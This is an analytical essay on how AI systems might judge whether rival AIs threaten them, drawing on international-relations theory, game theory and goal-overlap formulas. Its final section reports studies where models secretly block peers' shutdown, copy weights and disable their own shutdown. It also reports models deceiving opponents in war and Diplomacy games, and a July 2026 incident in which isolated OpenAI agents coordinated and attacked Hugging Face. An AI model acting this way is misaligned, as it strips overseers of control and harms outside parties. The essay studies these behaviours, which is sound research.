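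Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This arrangement would break if one programmer added a single space. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", by Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014), describes a sturdier program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their code is quite different. To see why, suppose a proof existed that both would cooperate. Each program would find it and cooperate, so the proof's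 conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that when a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement. The proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, and each program finds it.

Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) replaces the proof with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result. This chance of cooperating outright stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always defected against this one would earn 1.2 on average (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

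Language models can already play games by writing programs that can read their opponents' code. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in "Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games". The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies, so being able to read the code did not make every player honest.

Those programs were short, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much of interest about them. Tennenholtz's original rule does carry over, because two systems can compare cryptographic fingerprints of their weights to confirm that they match. But copies with the same weights may have opposing instructions, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too. It might be more practical to hand one decision to a small program that both sides can read. For example, two systems sharing a data centre could let a thirty-line program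 divide the chips between them. The judging system would then know how the rival will act on the chips, but would learn nothing new about its other plans.

### The copy examined and the copy running

A judging system that has examined a model thoroughly still has to establish that the rival operating in the world is running that model. In "Model Equality Testing" (2024), Irena Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The providers may only have compressed the models to save money, but their customers had no easy way to tell.

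Matching weights would not establish a rival's goals either, since a bank's customer-service agent and a criminal's phishing agent might run on the same model with different instructions and tools. Secure hardware can in principle certify which files a machine has loaded, but the judging system would have to trust the hardware and know that the rival had no other machines.

Even a correct reading of another system's goals can become outdated when somebody retrains the model, and a narrow change in training can have broad effects. In "Emergent Misalignment," Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, though none of the training examples mentioned such views.

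Suppose an inspection lowers the judging system's estimate of b from 10% to 1%. Each month there is a 10% chance that the rival's developer retrains it, which would make the inspection uninformative and return the estimate to 10%. After six months there is a 47% chance that the rival has been retrained, so the judging system should estimate b at about 5.2%. After seven months, less than half the benefit of the inspection remains.

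Rosato's worry about the future applies differently to an AI rival. A president can change her mind overnight, but a model's weights stay the same unless someone edits them. With the same instructions and memories, the rival would behave next year much as it does today. Its goals can therefore be far more stable than a leader's, but they can also change completely in an afternoon, and the judging system may not learn of the change.

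### Whether AI systems would do better than states

The argument that AI systems will read one another's intentions better than governments do needs several premises. The reconstruction below separates them and covers how each is affected if the rival's weights are unavailable.

| Premise | If the judging system has the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files largely determine what the rival would do in a given situation | Plausible | Equally plausible, but of little use |
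| The judging system can examine those files | True for the weights; instructions and memories may still be missing | False |
| It can work out from them whether the rival would make a power bid | Partly true, through private simulations, probes and raw reasoning | Weak, because only tests that the rival may recognise remain |
| The files match the rival that is running | It can check by comparing fingerprints, if the rival's hardware cooperates | It can only compare patterns of answers |
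| The rival's goals won't change before the judgement matters | Uncertain, though repeated inspection helps | Uncertain |
| Governments have no equally good way to read leaders | Plausible | Doubtful |

Having the weights therefore matters most for the second and third premises, on which most of the argument depends. Without the weights, a judging system can still read a rival's specifications and test its public versions far more often than diplomats can meet a foreign leader. But governments often have generations of dealings with one another to judge by, while a new model may have a record of a few weeks.

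Developers closely guard the weights of many of the most capable models. A judging system would be most likely to have access to a rival's weights if it worked for the same company as the rival, or if the rival's developer had released them publicly. It could also steal them, but the theft would look like the start of an attack. The rival's developer could not know that the thief wanted only reassurance, which is another instance of Jervis's security dilemma.

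A rival could also offer its weights for inspection as a costly signal, but doing so is risky even for an honest rival. Anyone with a copy of the weights can search them for weaknesses and practice tricking the system, and the developer loses its most valuable secret. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about the rival's goals. It would be more suspicious if an independent inspector held the weights, ran tests that both sides had agreed on and released only the results, because an honest rival would then risk less by agreeing.

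Until something like that exists, the judging system's estimates will depend as much on its access to rivals as on their actual goals. Suppose two harmless rivals have equal strength and the same goals, but one has open weights and the other is closed. The judging system starts with b at 10% for each. If inspection lowers b to 1% for the open rival, and nothing comparable is possible for the closed one, the closed rival will look ten times as threatening.

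## How similar goals change the threat

If a judging system could inspect a rival completely and found that they both wanted the same thing, the rival might still be a threat. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Immanuel Kant repeats a promise attributed to Francis I of France, that whatever his "brother" Charles V wanted, he wanted too. Both rulers wanted Milan, and they repeatedly went to war over it.

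### Shared outcomes, shared prizes and shared reasoning

Two AI systems want the same outcome if the same state of the world, such as the end of malaria, would satisfy both. They want the same prize if each wants something for itself that only one can have, such as control of a power grid. Their goals could then be written in identical words, but "I" would refer to a different system in each. They reason alike if they tend to draw the same conclusions from the same information, whatever their goals.

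| Pair of systems | Share an outcome | Want the same prize | Reason alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from two developers, both trying to eradicate malaria | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Copies of one model, planning routes for the same shipping company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copies of one model, trading for competing funds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two very different models, each trying to control the same grid | No | Yes | No |

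Similar goals reduce an AI system's loss from a rival's victory only when both systems want the same outcome. If each wants to rule, the similarity can make the threat worse, because the rival has a motive to bid for power and would leave little for the other system. Similar reasoning doesn't directly change the loss, but it makes a rival easier to predict and may help the two systems cooperate.

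### When a rival's victory would be a loss

Goal overlap is how much of what the judging system values would come about if the rival got its way, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a victory gives the rival complete control, the term v in the threat formula equals the overlap, o, and the formula becomes:

threat = b × s × (q − o)

The rival is a threat only if the overlap is below q, the baseline value the judging system expects if nobody makes a power bid. The table uses a 10% chance of a bid and a 50% chance that it succeeds. A negative figure means the judging system would expect to gain.

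| Baseline value | Rival with overlap 0.3 | Rival with overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.015 | −0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

A system that expects only 0.1 under the present order gains if a rival with an overlap of 0.3 wins, even though that rival would ignore most of what the system values. A system that expects 0.6 loses if the same rival wins, and one that expects 0.9 could lose even to a rival whose goals are close to its own.

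Doubling the rival's chance of success would double every figure in the table without changing any signs. A stronger rival is more dangerous to the systems that would lose from its victory and more attractive to those that would gain. Walt similarly remarks that a strong state can reward its friends as well as punish its enemies.

Two systems with overlapping goals can also pose unequal threats to each other. Suppose the judging system wants to preserve a forest, while the rival wants to preserve the forest and a river, and values them equally. The judging system would have no reason to fear the rival, whose victory would still preserve the forest. But the rival could have good reason to fear the judging system, whose victory might preserve only half of what the rival values.

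### What the threshold assumes

If the rival wins control of only a share k of what matters and the rest goes on as before, v is k × o + (1 − k) × q. The difference between q and v is then k × (q − o), so an incomplete victory makes the gain or loss smaller but does not change the threshold.

Damage from a failed bid raises the threshold for wanting a rival to try. Suppose the system with a baseline of 0.1 is judging the rival with an overlap of 0.3, and a failed bid would reduce that baseline to zero. The system would gain 0.2 if the rival succeeded and lose 0.1 if it failed, so it should want the rival to try only if the chance of success is above one in three. A discontented system might therefore withhold support while a rival is weak and give it later, when the rival is more likely to succeed.

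The formula also treats value as linear, so a certain 0.3 is worth as much as a 30% chance of everything and a 70% chance of nothing. A cautious system might prefer the certain 0.3. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of what it got, even a certain 0.1 would be worth about 0.32 to it and the gamble only 0.3, so it would prefer the present order.

The overlap between two systems' goals may also not be proportional to the number of goals they share. A system that looks after a collection of watercolours needs low humidity and dim light. A rival that also wanted low humidity but preferred sunlit galleries would share half of these requirements, but the paintings would still fade, so the overlap would be close to 0.

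Agreement also varies by subject. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) adapts a model of human disputes to groups of people and AI systems. Its misalignment scores depend on the agents involved, the subject area and how much weight each agent gives to its preferences. For example, a rival might achieve 90% of what can be done about disease and 10% of what can be done about privacy. A judging system that gives disease 70% of the weight and privacy 30% has an overlap of 0.66 with this rival, while one with the reverse weights has an overlap of 0.34. If both have a baseline of 0.5, the first would welcome the rival's victory and the second would fear it.

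The overlap between agents' goals can also change. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, argue that alignment among several agents depends heavily on whether their surroundings are collaborative, cooperative or competitive. Two copies of a purchasing agent might work well together in one company's warehouse but become opponents when two companies send them to the same auction.

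### Ideologies that unite states and ideologies that divide them

In international relations, the nearest thing to overlapping goals is shared ideology. The political scientist Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005) that the greater the ideological distance between two states' leaders, the more likely they are to see each other as threats.

Haas (2012), in *Ideologies and International Relations*, describes two ways this happens. Leaders tend to assume the worst about the intentions of ideological enemies, even when those enemies are cooperating with them. They also fear that an enemy's success abroad will encourage its sympathisers at home. In the 1930s both fears kept Britain and France from allying with the Soviet Union against Germany. The French prime minister Léon Blum wrote that the fear of communism was neutralising the fear of Germany.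 In March 1939, the month Germany occupied Prague, Neville Chamberlain told his sister that he had "the most profound distrust of Russia". Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only in 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

Ideological enemies sometimes ally. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, argues that whether they do depends partly on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home. An AI system might be vulnerable in a similar way. If a rival succeeds, the judging system's developer may copy the rival's training methods, and the judging system's next version might then share the rival's goals without any attack by the rival.

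Walt was more sceptical, concluding in *The Origins of Alliances* that ideology is a weaker motive for alliances than balancing, that many apparently ideological alliances are really responses to a common threat, and that some ideologies make their followers more likely to compete than to ally. He argues that these ideologies are divisive because they call for a single movement under a single leader, so each government that accepts one has a claim to lead and threatens the others' independence. Monarchies, by contrast, can recognise each other as legitimate without one of them being in charge, as can liberal democracies.

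Pan-Arabism, the movement to unite the Arab countries, is one of Walt's main examples. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 under Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Syrian officers who resented Egyptian control broke up the union three years later. Branches of the Ba'ath party, which also preached Arab unity, came to rule both Syria and Iraq. The two governments became bitter enemies, and when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Syria sided with Iran.

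Walt may have understated the role of ideology in alliances. In *Unity in Action*, Lebovic applied a statistical technique called factor analysis to records of conflict and cooperation in the Middle East, including a set covering 1948 to 1978. He argues that the strength and duration of Arab alignments against Israel show that ideology mattered more than Walt allowed. But he also calls those alignments impermanent, which fits Walt's view that common beliefs don't hold rivals together for long.

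China and the Soviet Union provide evidence for both Haas and Walt. Haas points to the 1950s, when the Soviet Union gave China massive aid. Stalin had told an associate that if socialism won in China and other countries followed, its victory throughout the world would be guaranteed. Walt points to the split that followed, in which Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960 and the two armies fought on the border in 1969. Much had changed besides ideology, including China's strength, so it's impossible to isolate one cause. Still, the alliance worked best while Beijing accepted Moscow's leadership and fell apart after Mao began to challenge it. Both governments wanted world communism, but they came to compete over which of them would lead it.

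An AI system judging a rival should therefore consider what the rival's goal implies for other systems with the same goal. Two systems that want every hospital to have good diagnoses resemble two democracies, but if each wants every hospital to rely on its own diagnoses, they resemble the governments in Damascus and Baghdad.

### What surveys of voters add

Historical cases rarely separate ideology from the other differences between states, but a survey experiment can. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a hypothetical country close to building nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't, and asked whether they would support a military strike against its nuclear sites.

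| Respondents | Supported striking a non-democracy | Supported striking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| British | About 34% | About 21% |
| American | About 53% | About 42% |

Because the researchers chose the descriptions at random, the gap of 11 to 13 percentage points must come from the word "democracy" or from something respondents inferred from it. Most of the effect arose because respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. Expectations about the cost of the strike or its chance of failing mattered much less.

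Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, proposed that respondents were reacting to race, because they assumed that a democracy would be mostly white. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*. In an earlier survey with a similar scenario, respondents had described the imaginary country in their own words, and none of the hundreds of descriptions mentioned skin colour. In Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy's own experiments, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one. The reply is convincing on this point, though people asked directly about race do guess "white" more often for a democracy.

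*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* raises a more serious problem for treating these results as evidence about similarity. It reports a large survey experiment in China, where the public showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies as Western publics do. Chinese respondents don't live in a democracy, so similarity of government can't explain their answers. They may think that democracies are less aggressive, or that voters would restrain a democracy's leaders. An AI system could likewise find a rival reassuring because the rival has effective overseers, even if the two systems' goals have little in common.

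Similarity in political ideology may still matter. *The Ideological Peace* (2026), a preprint, finds that people see foreign countries as less threatening when the countries share their left-wing or right-wing views, and that this effect adds to the effect of democracy. All these experiments measure attitudes to invented situations, and a government facing a real crisis may act differently.

### Unrelated goals in a simulated world

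If two AI systems had unrelated goals, one might expect each to be indifferent to the other's power. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and the posts that led up to it tested this idea in small simulated worlds. As Harris explains, the work began with a definition of power from the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues. An agent's power in a given position is roughly the reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. A position that keeps many options open scores highly.

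In the simplest world, two agents called the human and the AI moved around a grid of nine squares. Each agent could occupy any square, including the other's, which gives 81 possible arrangements. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions. The human learned first, while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated how much power each agent had in every arrangement.

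When the two agents always had identical goals, their power had a correlation of 1. The human was slightly better off when the AI was in the central square and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the freedom on behalf of both.

When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' power was about −0.5. Arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though neither agent's goals involved the other's success and neither could block the other. The human did worst when the AI had the most options.

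Harris and Suo then mixed the two conditions, giving the agents identical goals in some draws and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' power stayed negative until their goals were identical in about 20% of draws, when it reached zero.

This suggests that a judging system can't assume a rival with unrelated goals is harmless. But the 20% figure doesn't estimate the overlap at which a real rival stops being a threat. It depends on how the researchers mixed the goals, and it measures the correlation between goals across many possible worlds, while the threshold in the formula concerns how much of one system's goal a victory would achieve. The simulation also favored the AI, because the human could never adapt to it. Two systems that learned at the same speed might find compromises that the simulated human could not.

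In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges a broader argument, often made alongside such results, that AI systems would seek power because it is useful for many goals. His criticism bears more on b than on the loss from a victory. The grid can show that one agent's freedom leaves another worse off, but not that a real system would make a bid for power.

Harris and Suo warn that a high correlation can also hide a disastrous disagreement. Suppose a rival ranks 100 possible futures, scoring the worst 1 and the best 100. The judging system gives the same scores, except that it gives the rival's favourite 0 instead of 100. The correlation between their scores is 0.94, but a rival with complete control would choose its favourite, which is the worst future on the judging system's list. If the rival wins, the outcome for the judging system depends on whether they agree about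 the future the rival would choose, not on how closely they agree on average.

### How reasoning alike could produce cooperation

Two copies of a model that work for competing funds may be able to cooperate even if they want opposite results. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), suppose a player believes there is a probability r that the other will make the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is 3r if it cooperates and r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r, if it defects. Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

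Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound. Its defenders say that a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Critics reply that the copy's choice is already settled, or at least independent of the player's, so defecting gains more whatever the copy does. An AI system's own view of the dispute would matter more than a philosopher's, and a system judging a rival can't assume that the rival accepts the argument for cooperating.

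"Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium", by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), avoids the dispute by letting the players observe how similar they are before they choose. They see only a single number that measures how much their decision rules differ, whereas program equilibrium requires each player to read the other's entire code. Suppose each follows the rule "cooperate if the difference is small, otherwise defect". If one secretly switches to always defecting, the difference grows, so the other defects too, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3. The paper proves that one such number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. In its experiments, simple neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way.

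A similarity score has to be honestly reported and measure the right thing. Two chatbots could agree on every chemistry question and differ only in how they treat a weakened competitor. A rival might also make itself similar only in the respects the score covers.

A power bid is also a poor match for the prisoner's dilemma, because the two sides are rarely in the same position. If the rival controls 90 units of resources and the judging system 10, the rival faces a temptation that the judging system doesn't. The judging system's restraint is then weak evidence of what the rival will do, even if the two run on identical weights. Similar reasoning may be most useful earlier, while the systems are still roughly equal and could agree on limits that neither could easily break later.

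### How alike real AI systems would be

Copies of one model reason alike, but they share a goal across deployments only if they were trained to pursue a particular outcome, such as accurate weather forecasts. Developers mostly train commercial models to serve whoever gives the instructions, so copies serving different people can have different goals. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how many systems would support the model's bid for power.

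Successors are less alike, but developers often train a new model partly on an older one's output. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The preference did not transfer when the two models started from different base models. Goals might therefore pass between generations of a model family without anyone intending it. But deliberate retraining could remove them, and Betley's experiment with insecure code, described earlier, shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior widely.

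Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and some evidence suggests they are becoming more alike. "Utility Engineering" (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar preferences. "Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight" (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models also make more similar mistakes. Both papers tested models that are now old.

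Similar preferences in a questionnaire don't guarantee a high overlap, since leading models often disagreed in Zhang's tests. A system that won a bid for power would face many hard cases its training never covered, such as how to treat the systems that had opposed it. Models could disagree about those cases even if they agreed on nearly everything users ask about.

Still, goal overlap should tend to be highest among copies that pursue the same outcome, roughly speaking, lower between a model and its successor, and lower still between models from different developers. Copies with opposing instructions may overlap least, even less than unrelated models, because they compete for the same thing.

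### Mistaken similarity and mistaken difference

The judging system acts on the overlap it perceives, which may be far from the real one. Suppose its baseline is 0.6 and it believes a rival's overlap is 0.8. It would expect to gain 0.2 from the rival's victory, so it might help the rival win. If the real overlap is 0.2, it would lose 0.4 instead.

A judging system could readily make this mistake about a rival that writes as it does. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for ability. If a judging system has the same bias when it assesses intentions, it may mistake a familiar style for a shared goal. It may also try to predict a rival by asking what it would do in the rival's place, which works only if the two have similar goals as well as similar reasoning. A rival that knew this could easily imitate the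 judging system's style, so style is a poor signal in Jervis's sense.

The opposite mistake can lead to needless conflict. Suppose two systems from different developers both want to eradicate malaria, but each has read only the other's marketing. Neither can be sure that the other would finish the work, so each hoards chips and makes hidden backups of itself in case it has to finish alone. Each then sees the other doing this, which looks like preparation for a bid for power. They could end up fighting over hardware even though their goals are the same.

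Which mistake is worse depends on how well the system expects to do under the present order. A system that expects 0.9 can lose up to 0.9 by trusting the wrong rival, but can gain no more than 0.1 by trusting the right one. A system that expects 0.1 can lose no more than 0.1 and gain up to 0.9. A contented system should therefore demand strong evidence that a rival shares its goals, while a discontented one has reason to take the chance on much weaker evidence.

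## How current models treat other AI systems in tests and incidents

No one appears to have observed an AI system deciding whether to resist another's bid for power. But researchers have given models the chance to switch off other models, and have had models play against each other in games of war and diplomacy. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission and left a long record of how they regarded one another.

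### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues placed a model in a fictional company called OpenBrain and gave it routine work, such as grading a second model's answers or clearing files off a server. If the first model followed its instructions, the company would shut the second model down or delete its weights. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this. The researchers call the second model a peer and call acting to save it peer-preservation.

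Every model tested acted to protect other AI models at least some of the time. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists seven models from six developers, and the later conference abstract adds an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a copy of a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

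The researchers also varied the history between the two models. A company file or a stored memory described their past work together and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected trusted peers the most, but every model sometimes protected peers that had been uncooperative.

The study bears on only one of Walt's factors, perceived intentions, because a record of cooperation is evidence of how the peer would behave in future. It did not vary the peer's resources, access or ability to attack. The peer was also about to lose everything, so it was the opposite of a rising rival. Still, a model that protects even peers it has reason to distrust might be slow to report one that was planning a bid for power.

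*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, published on the forum LessWrong, repeated parts of the study with five of the models. The models again protected trusted peers more in most scenarios, but the rates often differed from the published ones, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the direction of the effect.

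The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. To explain its original results, Potter's team had suggested that models may be reluctant to harm any other agent, or that they may feel "something resembling AI solidarity" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). The human comparison favours the first explanation but isn't conclusive, because failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that none exists, and the replication made the comparison in only one of the study's three settings.

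Peer-preservation also varied with reasoning length and model size. When models in the replication could reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more than larger ones did. The larger models may be better behaved, or they may only be better at recognising a test.

A separate criticism is that the prompts may encourage the behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of AI systems resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that emphasis, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. But a file that rates a colleague 9.5 out of 10 for trust is also a strong hint about what matters in the story.

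The models may also have recognised it as a story. OpenBrain is the name of the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read work of fiction about AI systems escaping human control. Potter's team ran one kind of scenario in software that companies use for real AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often saved the peer's weights. But the peer was still fictional, so the model could have been completing a familiar plot, or imitating the loyalty that people show to colleagues in much of what they write.

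The presence of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found even larger effects in an experiment with four models. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% when the scenario included a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The paper also describes one group of models that complied with the instructions. In Potter's study, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would lose a partner if Gemini were gone. If that reasoning drove its behaviour, a model can gain a stake in another system's survival just by reading that the two have worked together, whereas states take longer to form attachments and usually want something in return.

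### Crises and alliances between models

The peer AI has nothing to do in shutdown scenarios, but in a strategy game it can threaten, promise and lie, and the model being tested has to predict its next move.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which gave 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so Payne could measure how honest each model was and whether its opponents noticed.

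The models rated less reliable opponents as less credible. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time, and opponents rated it highly credible in 21% of assessments. The other two models' actions matched 72% to 75% of the time, and opponents rated them highly credible in about half of assessments. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but it usually went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It gave up little by being honest when stakes were low, so its good record was a poor signal of what it would do in a nuclear crisis.

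GPT-5.2's reputation misled opponents in a different way. It was restrained in games with no deadline and lost all four against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and defeated it. In one of those two games, Gemini had noted that the habit might be hiding a real attack but still predicted a milder move. Random accidents built into the simulation made both escalations more severe than GPT-5.2 had chosen.

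This is a small example of Rosato's warning about past behaviour. Gemini's record of its opponent was accurate, but it came from circumstances that no longer held. Payne acknowledges that he could not isolate the effect of the deadlines, because he built them into particular scenarios, which also differed in other ways.

The models also explained one another's behaviour by their own standards. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept exceeding its stated intentions and attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Claude's reasoning shows that it often did this deliberately. An AI that made this mistake might try to reassure a rival that was deceiving it.

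The models also cite power in their reasoning. Gemini predicted that its opponent would hold back, partly because it estimated its own nuclear advantage at 95%. Claude once justified a large escalation by describing itself as a declining leading power that couldn't let its rival gain territory. These remarks show that the models can make arguments about power, but not that power changed their decisions, because a model trained on books about strategy can easily supply a strategic reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

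Payne's two states differed in several ways. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader more willing to take risks. If a model feared the second state, the reason could have been its army, its leader or both. To isolate the effect of strength, Payne would have had to change one side's strength and leave everything else the same.

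There was also no third state, so no model could choose an ally. The closest option to bandwagoning was to make a concession. The models had eight to choose from, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. Walt expected a weak state with no allies to accommodate a threatening one fairly often. The models' refusal to do so may reflect how they judge opponents, or only how they understand a game with a winner and a loser.

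Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players can choose their allies as they compete for supply centres, which are cities and other territories on a map of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing enforces their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the game. For every model except Claude 4 Opus, the model's view of its relations with the other players worsened steeply as it gained supply centres.

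These ratings are the leader's own, so they show only that a rising player sees the others as enemies. The others may have turned against it, which would be balancing, or it may have started to see them as targets. Walt's theory is about how the other players see the rising one, which these ratings don't measure.

Another result looks more like a response to strength. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attacked weaker opponents aggressively but was much more restrained against stronger ones. "Stronger" here means that the opponent was a better model, not that it held more supply centres. Kimi-K2 may have recognised that these opponents were dangerous, or they may have left it fewer chances to attack.

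Reputation would have been hard to use in these games because each model broke, on average, between 35% and 51% of its promises. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes rather than betrayals, since a model can promise to support an ally's army and then issue the wrong order. Either way, the victim sees the same thing, as a government does when an ally fails to turn up.

Diplomacy has rough equivalents of all four of Walt's factors. Supply centres measure a player's power, borders make some players closer than others, armies can attack, and promises give evidence of intentions. But the rules tie these factors together. A player can support exactly as many armies and fleets as it has supply centres, so aggregate power and offensive capability rise together. A player who breaks a promise to take a supply centre becomes stronger and less trustworthy in the same move. Recorded games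 could show that other players turn against such a player, but it would be hard to tell which change they were reacting to.

A third approach is to ask models for advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and co-authors, measures which foreign policies language models prefer. Models that give sensible advice about alliances between governments might still act quite differently toward another AI system. Neither Payne's crises nor the Diplomacy games varied power, signs of intent and reputation independently.

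It seems to matter which model is judging. Payne describes earlier work in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so badly hurt their scores. If models differ this much in a simple game, a theory that treats all judging systems alike will leave out a lot. This was less of a problem for Walt, because he could assume that most governments wanted to survive and had roughly the same idea of how to do it.

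### What OpenAI's agents wrote about one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on hacking exercises, many of them impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a shared message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

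According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents wrote excitedly about discovering one another: "We've found other agents!" They called each other peers and the whole group the collective. They shared discoveries freely, and METR saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Some agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could help the others. Recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One reluctant agent reasoned, "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then seems to have agreed out of fairness. But another agent dropped a risky version of an experiment it had invented, because it judged that the likely benefit to others did not justify the risk to its own score.

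Most of the agents that joined the attack stood to gain, though their joining also looks like solidarity. METR used an AI system to label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how their exercises would be scored | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
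| Another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

METR had no time to check the labels carefully. If they are roughly right, only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others when they joined, while almost all sought information that could help with their own exercises.

The agents also weren't competing for anything. One agent's passing score took nothing from another, and a trick that fooled the scoring system would have worked for everyone. Under the threat formula, even a powerful peer posed almost no threat, because the agents had little reason to expect a loss from another's success. One agent did become powerful: it had a large budget and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others took up its projects and passed on parts of the work. They resembled followers gathering around a leader, but we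 can't infer from this what they would have done if the leader's success had prevented theirs.

A few agents objected to one another's conduct. One concluded that another's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems, though it continued to use stolen access. A third found a way to email a researcher for access to data and asked the board for permission, but ethical concerns stopped that plan. METR found that agents often knew the attack was outside their assignment, but that such hesitation very rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

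The agent that stayed out is the closest example of Walt's perceived intentions. It judged another agent by its actions, and the other agent's strength played no part in the reasoning METR reports. But one refusal is far too little evidence to support a theory.

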